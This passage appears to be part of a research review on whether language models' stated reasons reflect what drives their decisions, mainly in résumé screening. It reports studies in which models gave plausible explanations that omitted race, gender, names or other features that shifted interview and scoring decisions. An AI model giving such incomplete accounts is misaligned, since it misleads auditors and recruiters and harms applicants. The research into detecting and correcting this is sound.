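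Withholding information also removes things that the model would have used openly. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had users introduce themselves and their opinions before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that took no account of the user would disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of answers with chain of thought and in 14.7% with factored decomposition. However, the model had been reasoning explicitly about the user's views, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the separate calls had probably just failed to pass those views on. They therefore did not count the result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness. A hiring pipeline's bias figures could likewise improve because its separate calls lose information.

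### When the passed text carries the feature

Haddad's name cannot affect the SQL call because the program copied the entries without interpreting them. If a language model does the copying, the guarantee is weaker. Christian and Mazor let models write their own redacted prompts. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore both, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 78%.

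Résumés contain many clues besides pronouns. One of Haddad's job entries might mention an Arab community charity, and a college can suggest an applicant's race. An extraction call that has read the whole résumé might also write that Hughes "maintained" a database but that Haddad "helped to maintain" it. The summary would then pass on the effect of the name even though it omits the name itself. Copying the text by program keeps the wording unchanged, but it would also copy the mention of the charity.

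In factored decomposition, the call that chooses the sub-questions receives the whole original question, so that question can also influence which sub-questions are chosen. An employer can easily prevent this by writing the sub-questions for a job before anyone applies and using the same ones for every applicant.

### When the last call ignores the sub-answers

The last call in factored decomposition also includes the original question, so the model can ignore the sub-answers and answer the question directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain some of the 9.2-point drop that a suggested answer still caused.

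In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this on tasks where the intermediate answers completely determine the result. The task most like résumé scoring was marking students' chemistry answers. The model filled in a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) and gave a total. The researchers then changed entries in the rubric and asked for the total again, with the student's answer still visible to the model.

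Qwen3-235B, the largest of the twelve models, gave a total that matched its own rubric in 83% of cases before the change, but in only 70% both before and after it. On three of the four tasks, the average drop across the models was around 20 percentage points. When Qwen3-235B had to predict the output of short computer programs, its figure fell from 74% to 16%. It could apparently work out the output from the program itself, so it had little need for the intermediate steps that Somov and colleagues had edited. A model that can judge a whole résumé might likewise rely little on a list of extracted facts.

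Telling models to treat the intermediate structure as the ultimate truth gave small and inconsistent improvements. Having them pass it to a program that computed the result worked much better, usually reducing the gap to less than three points. This is a good reason to have ordinary code add up the scores in a hiring tool.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, found a similar weakness in a question-answering pipeline with separate calls. One call proposes an answer with a rationale, and a second call checks them against the evidence, gives the final answer and judges whether the evidence supports it. Zhang and Wu changed only the rationale. When they added a factual error to it, the judgement of support changed in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the question set and the type of error, but the final answer changed in only 2% to 30%. Removing the rationale changed accuracy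 by at most one point.

The rationale would have been on file in every case, and an auditor might well have assumed the answer was based on it. But the checking call also had the evidence and the proposed answer, so it mostly didn't need the rationale. When Zhang and Wu withheld the proposed answer on HotpotQA, errors in the rationale changed the final answer somewhat more often, in 13% or 22% of cases depending on the type of error.

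Separate calls make at least some of this visible. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to settle disputes between the user and someone else, and showed it the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict in 79% of cases, and more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). The record includes both the blind verdict and the final one, so a reader can find the cases where GPT-4.1 overruled the copy, whereas a single call would have left only the final verdict.

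### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated all of the 2023 tests on current reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The closest repeat is by Luo and colleagues, who wrote their own version of factored decomposition and ran it on three recent open models. They used 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. In one, two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, sit on a conference panel, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. This question is closer to hiring than questions about when bands formed.

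They measured faithfulness with Matton and colleagues' correlation.

| Model | Ordinary prompting | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 |

All three correlations were higher with factored decomposition, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. For Gemma, the interval is 0.38 to 0.83 with ordinary prompting and 0.51 to 0.91 with factored decomposition. On Mayne and colleagues' prediction measure, factored decomposition did slightly better on the two Qwen models and worse on Gemma. These results are compatible with a modest benefit but don't establish one.

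Factored decomposition also failed to reduce the number of influential factors that the explanations left out, at least on Qwen3.5-27B, the model for which Luo and colleagues give counts. With ordinary prompting, the explanations left out 12 such factors. Luo and colleagues' own method cut that number to 6. It deletes the parts of the question that the first explanation didn't cite, then asks again in a fresh call. The method worked less well on Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different factors each time they asked. Similarly, if the reasons for Haddad's score don't mention her name, a screening tool could delete the name, score her again and keep the second score.

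The evidence on reasoning models is thinner and mostly comes from single calls. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of 16 leading models on sentiment and mathematics problems. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time, while some models trained to reason relied on their steps more. Even when a model relies on its steps, they may omit something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a planted hint in only 74.8% of the responses that the hint had influenced.

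Zhang and Wu used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, as the checking call in a pipeline. Errors in the rationale changed its judgement of support in only 2% to 8% of cases. They suggest that the model may have worked out the support from the evidence instead of relying on the rationale. An employer might welcome that, since a bad intermediate text would do less damage, but an auditor would learn less from the text on file because it would have had little influence on the verdict.

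### The price of withholding the original

The obvious remedy is to give the last call only the sub-answers, without the original document. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces performance on mathematics problems. They ran 21 open models in pipelines of three or more calls, and compared pipelines where each call saw only the previous call's output with pipelines where every call also saw the original problem.

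Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of one set of problems in a single call, 82.0% in a pipeline where every call included the problem, and 45.0% in the restricted pipeline. The older Gemma-3-12B fell from 79.5% in a single call to 15.0% in the restricted pipeline. These are extreme cases, and the losses were smaller on the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly. Résumé facts may pass between calls with less loss than algebra does.

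Much of the loss occurred because an early call omitted information from the problem. When the first call in a three-call pipeline listed only the numbers in a problem, Gemma-3-12B scored 36.5 points lower than when every call received the problem. Asking the first call to also keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss to 7.0 points.

Facts in a résumé are also related to each other. For example, calculating Haddad's six years of SQL experience requires knowing which jobs she used it in. An extractor could list "SQL" under skills and the two jobs under work experience, as the six headings in Lo and colleagues' screener might encourage, without recording that she used SQL in those jobs. The score would then rest on a guess about how long she had used it.

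Showing the later calls the original text again recovers much of the lost accuracy, but with a résumé it would also show them the candidate's name. A designer has to choose between recovering that accuracy and hiding the name, or else carefully choose what the extraction step passes along.

Bu and colleagues also point out a gap in the 2023 experiment. Factored decomposition changed both the number of calls and the information available to each call, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't test separate calls that all included the original question. Their results therefore can't establish which change mattered. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that it was mainly the withheld information, at least for bias. If so, there is little reason to expect the same benefit from a pipeline that includes the full résumé in every call.

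### From band dates to strong candidates

Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on four sets of questions, all of which had right answers, and that they could not directly observe the model's actual reasoning. They did not test hiring or any similar task.

Some of the 2023 results should carry over to hiring. Withholding text works the same way for any task, so an answer about Haddad's SQL experience can be as free of her name's influence as the text used to produce it. The last call may depend more on the sub-answers in hiring than it did in 2023. The model could answer 72.8% of the quiz questions correctly with no reasoning or examples, so it often didn't need the sub-answers. It presumably has no information about Haddad beyond what the pipeline passes to it.

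The dates 1996 and 2004 are enough to settle the question about the bands, but the final judgement of a résumé is harder. Suppose the sub-answers about Haddad are six years of SQL, eight months leading three people and a project management certificate. These don't determine whether she is a "strong candidate". In the last call, the model has to decide how much each item counts, and the record doesn't contain those weights. Two models could therefore reach different judgements from the same three answers without their records showing why.

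A reviewer can still run the truncation and corruption tests on such a judgement, since neither needs a right answer. The biasing test measures lost accuracy, and there is no agreed correct score for Haddad, so a name swap would have to replace it.

An employer could also set the weights itself and have a program apply them, which Somov and colleagues' results would support. The record would then show exactly how the sub-scores produced the total. But some sub-scores, such as a rating of Haddad's leadership from 1 to 5, would also be judgements, and the record would not show the reasons for them.

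## Hiring decisions whose stated reasons left out what changed them

The best evidence about stated reasons in hiring comes from single calls in which a model reads a résumé, writes some reasoning and then gives a verdict. The reasoning can influence the verdict but still leave out something that changed it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found such omissions in several leading models of the time.

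### Identical résumés with different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. Models acting as screening agents then decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging in length from a reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

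Under these conditions the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warnings but added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Interview rates for Black and White candidates then diverged. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and reached 15 with particular warnings. A 12-point gap could mean that 52 in 100 Black candidates got an interview, compared with 40 in 100 White candidates with the same résumés.

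The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passage praising varied backgrounds from Meta's description, which suggests the models weren't only following the employer's stated wishes. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with a description of another company, Palantir.

The three commercial models had given these answers as a bare yes or no. When Karvonen and Marks asked them for one or two sentences of reasoning first, the gaps disappeared, so writing the reasoning evidently affected the verdicts. Then they told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps came back even though the models were still writing reasons. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An employer who tested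 such a tool without a selection limit would have found no gaps, and might have introduced the bias later by asking for a shorter shortlist.

### Opposite verdicts on one résumé

Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning that accompanied the biased decisions for mentions of race or gender, both by searching for keywords and by having GPT-4o read it. They found none with either method.

In the setting examined more closely, Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés flipped when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender either.

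The applicant in the printed example has about 20 years of information technology experience, a degree in electrical engineering and a military background. According to the prompt, more than 200 people had applied for 20 interviews.

| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Interview | Reject |
| Government and military career | Core skills would transfer | Counts against him |
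| Résumé format | Could be better, but a minor issue | Outdated, counts against him |
| Technical experience | May not quite match Meta's needs | Lacks modern technology experience |
| Location | Not raised | Missing, so a possible problem |

The two responses list mostly the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. The only new concern about Baker is that his location is missing, but the résumés are identical, so Williams's must be missing too.

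Either response would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them. She could check the reasons given in Baker's case against his résumé and find that he did spend his career in government. Roy and colleagues similarly checked in their audit whether a model's assessments were consistent with the résumé, but they say this does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

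Williams and Baker differ in both race and gender, so the example can't show which of the two mattered. Their different verdicts could also be due to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The overall gap of 10 to 11 points shows that names and pronouns changed some of the decisions, but not which of the 63 they changed. The reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of the 63, so in at least some it must have left out something that influenced the decision.

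### A college instead of a name

Removing the applicant's name may not be enough to fix this. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing, with one from each group in Washington and one in Atlanta.

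The open models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and a second one, which used names and a strict selection limit, the gaps in interview rates reached 7.6 points. A college can suggest things besides race, such as prestige or a strong department, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't rule these out from the interview rates alone.

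They also write in their abstract that a model's reasoning does not reveal this kind of bias either. The evidence for that is weaker, because they describe checking only the reasoning that commercial models gave in the name tests.

### Changing the model's internal representation of race

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the open models. A language model represents each small piece of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that points further along the direction express more of the concept.

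At each layer, the edit for race works as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, with cues that suggest a White person in some and a Black person in others. Average the activations for each group, which gives two points, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
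3. Find how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the White average lies at 4 along the direction and the Black average at 2, so the midpoint is 3. If a piece of a résumé produces an activation at 3.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 to bring it to 3. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of text.

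The gaps always fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the college gap, even though the direction came from invented scenarios rather than from résumés or colleges. This is the paper's best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

Changing the activations along two directions removed most of the gap while the résumé and the prompt stayed the same, which is causal evidence about the models' computation. A recruiter could not have learned this from the written reasons. However, Karvonen and Marks edited open models and read the reasons of commercial ones, so they did not show both the omission and its internal cause in a single model.

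Besides reducing bias, the edit probably made Gemma-3 12B more likely to accept candidates in general. With a company description in the prompt, it raised the share of candidates the model accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. But moving two equally sized groups to a rate between their original rates can change the average by at most half the gap between them. A 13.5-point rise would therefore need a gap of at least 27 points, and no gap in the study came close to that. The edit also lowered the four models' scores on a general-knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

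Few employers could use the method on a commercial tool, because it requires access to the model's activations. They can still change the name on a résumé and compare decisions, but they have to know which feature to change.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to propose the features to test. One model read 30 résumés and suggested features that might sway a decision. Another wrote two versions of each résumé, one with the feature more prominent and one with it less prominent or absent. For hiring, the first model suggested 260 features. The researchers dropped duplicates and any feature whose rewritten résumés also differed in other ways, which left 90.

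They define an unverbalised factor, which they call an unverbalized bias, by two conditions:

- Changing the feature shifts decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
- Among the pairs of résumés that received different decisions, the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30%.

"Bias" here means any systematic effect, fair or unfair. A preference for applicants with neater writing would count if the model didn't mention it.

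The first condition uses McNemar's test, which ignores all the pairs where both versions received the same verdict. Suppose a model gives different verdicts in 100 of 1,336 pairs that differ only in the name. If the name makes no difference, those 100 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Suppose instead that the model accepts only the version with the Black-sounding name in 70 pairs and only the other version in 30. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 tries. The size of the effect is:

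(70 − 30) ÷ 1,336 = 3.0 percentage points

Testing dozens of features makes it likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested. With 90 features, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 1,800 tries.

The second condition allows for some mentions because the model that checks for them makes mistakes. On 100 examples, its labels matched those of human readers 84% of the time, and it tended to flag mentions where they saw none. Such errors would make the method more likely to miss an unverbalised factor than to invent one. When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply secret biases to loan decisions, the method found 34 of 40.

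In the examples that Arcuschin and colleagues print, models cited the feature in only about 1% to 12% of changed decisions, which is too low for noise to be the whole explanation. Noise is a stronger objection to the 30% threshold, because many changed decisions may be due to chance. In the invented example, the 30 pairs that went against the trend suggest that about 30 of the other 70 were chance too. A model that mentioned the name only when the name had tipped the decision would then do so in about 40 of the 100 pairs. In a noisier test, it could fall below 30% even if it mentioned the name every time the name tipped the decision.

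The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 hiring inputs. The table shows the effects of gender and of names or memberships that suggest the candidate is Black. Some entries are ranges because the researchers tested several ways of signalling the same attribute.

| Model | Favouring women (points) | Favouring Black candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
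| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

The effects run in the same directions as those Karvonen and Marks found but are smaller, as one would expect when every model writes reasoning first. Arcuschin and colleagues used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and four of the same models, so their results confirm the finding with a new method and three more models but don't show that it holds for other applicants. About a third of the 52 effects they found across hiring, loans and university admissions have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The formula for those intervals assumes independent samples and ignores the pairing, which probably makes the effects look less certain than they are.

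The search also found that QwQ-32B accepted applicants who spoke Spanish 4.0 percentage points more often, an effect nobody had thought to test for. The job description didn't mention languages, and the model's stated reasons included Spanish in 11.8% of the decisions that changed. In the pair of decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues print, the reasons for accepting the applicant include that she is bilingual. The reason for rejecting the version without Spanish is that she lacks direct experience in information technology, but the accepted version lacked it too.

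### Most candidate factors were out in the open

A feature with a dash in the table may still have had an effect. Often the model's output mentioned the feature, which ruled it out as unverbalised. Across the three tasks and the six models other than Grok, 83% of the combinations of feature and model with no reported effect were excluded for this reason. In hiring alone, it was 68%, or 354 of 519. Only 21 combinations in hiring met both conditions.

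Some of the cited features had much larger effects than gender or race. In one test, changing an applicant's address from a distant country to the job's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location every time the decision changed. Evidence of a willingness to learn raised acceptance by 18 points, and the model always cited that too. A recruiter who read these reasons would have learned some of what affected the decisions.

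The 83% does not measure how faithful the reasons are. Models routinely discuss things like seniority and years of experience, and Arcuschin and colleagues dropped any feature that a model mentioned often enough in its ordinary responses. They dropped 80 of the 354 hiring features this way, without testing whether those features changed any decisions. The checker was also supposed to count a statement that a feature was "not a factor" as a citation, although a model may say this about a feature that did affect its decision.

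Models can differ widely in how often they mention race. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%, sometimes noting that an applicant's name suggested she belonged to a minority. A recruiter reading those responses would at least see that the model had detected the feature. But race also affected Grok's hiring decisions in ways its responses didn't mention, so frequent mentions of race did not guarantee a full account of its influence.

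Training a model to reason at length did not obviously make its stated reasons more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built from the same base, using loan applications. Both models openly cited about 97% of the significant effects, and each left out three. Earlier work with planted hints had found that reasoning models were far more likely to mention what had influenced them. A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" may be easier for a model to report than a slight preference for some names.

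### Counting both kinds of error

These two studies looked for influences that the models' stated reasons left out, but neither tested whether the stated reasons affected the decisions. For example, nobody removed Baker's military career from his résumé to see whether the model would then have accepted him.

The correlation that Matton and colleagues calculate between features' effects and their mentions catches both kinds of error. If p is the share of runs giving an answer before a change to a feature and p′ the share afterwards, the feature's effect is:

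effect = Σ p′ ln(p′ ÷ p)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and it is 0 if the change makes no difference. When GPT-3.5 compared two nursing candidates, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. After Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Putting these percentages directly into the formula gives gender an effect of 0.42, but none of the explanations mentioned gender. The explanations praised the younger woman's problem-solving skills in the first version and the older woman's experience in the second.

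In another question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to identify who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined.

| Feature | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
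| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

The explanations always cited a feature that barely affected the decision and never cited the one that affected it most. The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34 because their method also uses results from other questions, but with only three features the uncertainty is large.

GPT-4o's explanation was that the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help, so its original answer was partly due to caution about a sensitive subject. An employer's tool could similarly fail to rank two candidates and give a lack of detail in the résumés as the reason, when the cause was a mention of disability.

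On 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness and the more advanced GPT-4o scored 0.56, though both models are old and the uncertainty intervals are wide. GPT-3.5's omissions concealed social bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which more often concealed this kind of caution. An auditor who chose GPT-3.5 for its higher faithfulness score might therefore have gotten the more harmful omissions.

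### Removing what the reasons leave out

Luo and colleagues propose deleting whatever the first explanation didn't cite and asking the model again, which tries to repair omissions by changing the decision instead of the explanation. The method worked best on quiz questions where a hint they had added, such as a user saying which option they liked, had changed the model's answer. On these questions, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B.

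Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion made them less likely to acknowledge its influence. Without that instruction, Qwen acknowledged the opinion in about 23% of the cases where it had changed the answer, after an adjustment for chance, and Gemma did so in 12%. With the instruction, the figures fell to 2% and 0%. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's study warned against discrimination, which may similarly have made their models less likely to mention race.

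The benefit was less certain on the questions about social stereotypes. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but hardly moved for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.78 to 0.79. Combining the method with separate calls for sub-questions did better on both Qwen models, reaching 0.89 on the smaller one. On the larger one, the combination also cut the number of features that explanations cited despite their having little effect from 25 to 12. Deleting uncredited features can't by itself fix a reason that cites something irrelevant, because that item stays in the input.

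Luo and colleagues did not test résumés, where the reasons given for a score are often very short. If a tool explains Amira Haddad's score with "limited leadership experience" and then deletes everything the explanation didn't mention, it will remove her six years in logistics and her certificate as well as her name. The second score would be easy to explain, but only because the model scored her without most of her qualifications.

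The other problem is that a résumé line the model cites as a reason can also influence the score in a way the model doesn't mention. Suppose a model praises an applicant for belonging to the Howard alumni technology network. The method would keep that line, which could still affect the score by suggesting her race. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent when they often aren't.

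### How large the name effects are

None of this shows how much names influence hiring models in general. Several audits measured that directly in 2026, and their results differ in the size and direction of the effect.

The largest study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

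In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate salaries from résumés. In all ten combinations, the male versions of the résumés received higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in wording, with men more likely to be described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". A follow-up separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

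Other audits found little evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran published their plan beforehand and changed only the applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as changing the names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models that take actions on applications, reports that only 4 of 34 comparisons remained significant after correction, and that its sample may have been too small to detect more.

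Hoffmann and colleagues found that their model's scoring varied with candidates' gender and ethnicity, even though the model gave both very little direct weight. They suggest that the model used these characteristics to infer how competent or suitable a candidate was.

Measuring how large a bias is and checking whether the stated reasons leave it out require separate tests. Gao and colleagues measured only the size, because they told the models to answer with one word and no explanation. Keita and colleagues collected written recommendations, but from separate requests that didn't include the salary estimate. They say such a text is "not a record of how it reached its answer".

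A factor with a large effect on decisions can also appear in the stated reasons. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring tests, evidence of good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. If names have no effect on GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, leaving them out of its explanations is correct. Reducing bias could therefore remove this omission without improving the explanations. A model that treated Williams and Baker identically might still reject both and cite an outdated résumé format that had not affected its decision.

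## A pipeline that summarises a résumé before judging it

When Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, its prompt included their names. A pipeline can leave the name out of the call that makes the decision, but the name may still have influenced the summary that this call receives. Huy Nghiem and three colleagues at the University of Maryland tested for this in *Bias in the Tails*.

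The pipeline that Nghiem and colleagues studied summarises the résumé before scoring it, so the summary's wording can affect the score. In Lo and colleagues' screener, the summariser writes after the evaluator has set the scores.

### Nearly a million summaries

The researchers invented 1,073 résumés. They took the career histories from a dataset modelled on real ones and filled in each job with four task descriptions copied word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Most résumés came in five versions with different tasks, which made 5,118 in total. Each version went with three real job advertisements and eight names, one for every combination of two genders and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, summarised everything twice:

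5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries

Each summary has four sentences. The first three may contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explains how the applicant's experience fits the job. The models had to refer to each person as "the applicant" or "they". No summary contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% omitted the first name.

A single call wrote all four sentences after reading the name, the résumé and the advertisement. The experiment therefore tests what passes from a summarising call to a judging call, but not whether writing the facts and the evaluation in separate calls would help.

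### The facts held up better than the framing

A fact-checking model estimated how likely it was that the résumé supported each factual sentence, and most sentences passed under every name. One of the researchers and two language models then read 50 third sentences with low estimates. The researcher found three fabrications, and the two models found one and four. Most of the rest were fair paraphrases. The share of sentences describing each kind of work (analytical, managerial, technical or social) varied by less than two percentage points with the name.

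The facts were nearly always true, whatever the name, but they were not necessarily the same facts. A résumé with three jobs lists twelve tasks, too many to fit comfortably in three sentences, so an accurate summary can still leave out a candidate's best work. Nghiem and colleagues did not track which tasks each summary included. After they allowed for ordinary variation between runs, the wording of the third sentence changed with the name at least as much as the wording of the fourth in all four models.

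An earlier study of résumé summaries, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), compared averages across groups. Changing the race suggested by the résumé made some difference, while gender made almost none. The effect of race was largest for Mixtral 8x7B, where about 17% of the statistical tests found a difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

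Nghiem and colleagues looked at extreme cases as well as averages. They used a program to score the fourth sentence from 0 to 1 for agency, meaning how strongly the text presents someone as taking initiative. In one example, Llama summarised the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the fourth sentence cited the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board and communicate with stakeholders, and scored 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it cited "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored 0.90. Both versions are favourable, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to question it.

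Some of these differences are in content as well as tone, because an evaluative sentence can also leave out qualifications. In another pair, GPT-4o-mini's fourth sentence mentioned the applicant's project management and system implementation under one name, but user consultation under the other.

Such pairs are the most extreme of many thousands, so the researchers needed to know how often the wording changes when the name stays the same. They counted a shift in agency as large if it was bigger than 95% of the shifts between two runs with the same name, so by definition 5% of re-runs produce a large shift. For each model, the table compares re-runs with name swaps, using the two groups whose names produced large shifts most often.

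| Model | Average shift, same name run twice | Average shift, names swapped | Large shifts, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.025 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| Llama | 0.036 | 0.063 | 8.8% |
| Qwen | 0.054 | 0.077 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 5.3% |

Large shifts were rare and went in both directions about equally often. For Gemma, where the names were those of Asian men and White women, large shifts occurred 4.6% of the time in one direction and 5.0% in the other.

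Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the three open models are more sensitive to names than GPT-4o-mini. This holds when the variation after a name change is compared with the variation between re-runs with the same name. GPT-4o-mini's sentences varied the most overall, but they varied almost as much when the name stayed the same. An applicant who got one of the weaker sentences could be disadvantaged whether or not the name caused it.

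It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from race or gender and how much from editing the text at all. Swapping two names of the same race and gender, such as those of two White men, would help to separate these causes, but the experiment doesn't include such a swap. Swaps within a racial group produced fewer large shifts than swaps between groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the demographic contrast matters. But the names within each racial group shared a surname, so those swaps also changed less of the text.

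### Judging from the résumé, one sentence or the whole summary

To test whether the framing affects decisions, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Depending on the condition, the models received the résumé itself, only the evaluative sentence, or the whole summary. Each condition covered 5,000 cases, each pairing one résumé with one job under all eight names. The table gives the results for summaries that Gemma wrote.

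| Judge | What the judge saw | Average score range across names | Cases differing by 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

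The score range is the highest of a case's eight scores minus the lowest. The flip rate supposes that an employer passes everyone who scores at least 6, and asks how often two names would get different results. Eight names make 28 pairs. If k names pass, then k(8 − k) pairs contain one name that passes and one that fails, so the flip rate for the case is:

k(8 − k) ÷ 28

If four of the eight names pass, 16 of the 28 possible pairs of names have different outcomes, or 57%, which is the maximum. If seven pass, 7 of the 28 pairs differ, or 25%. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no pairs differ.

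The averages in the table understate how many applicants this affects. Any case with a split result contributes between 25% and 57% to the average, so an average of 8.8% means between 15% and 35% of cases had at least one name on the other side of the cut-off.

Both judges' scores were least stable when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence. Scores based on the whole summary were about as stable as scores based on the résumé, slightly more so with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and slightly less so with Gemma. Summarising therefore did little harm to stability as long as the judge also saw the facts.

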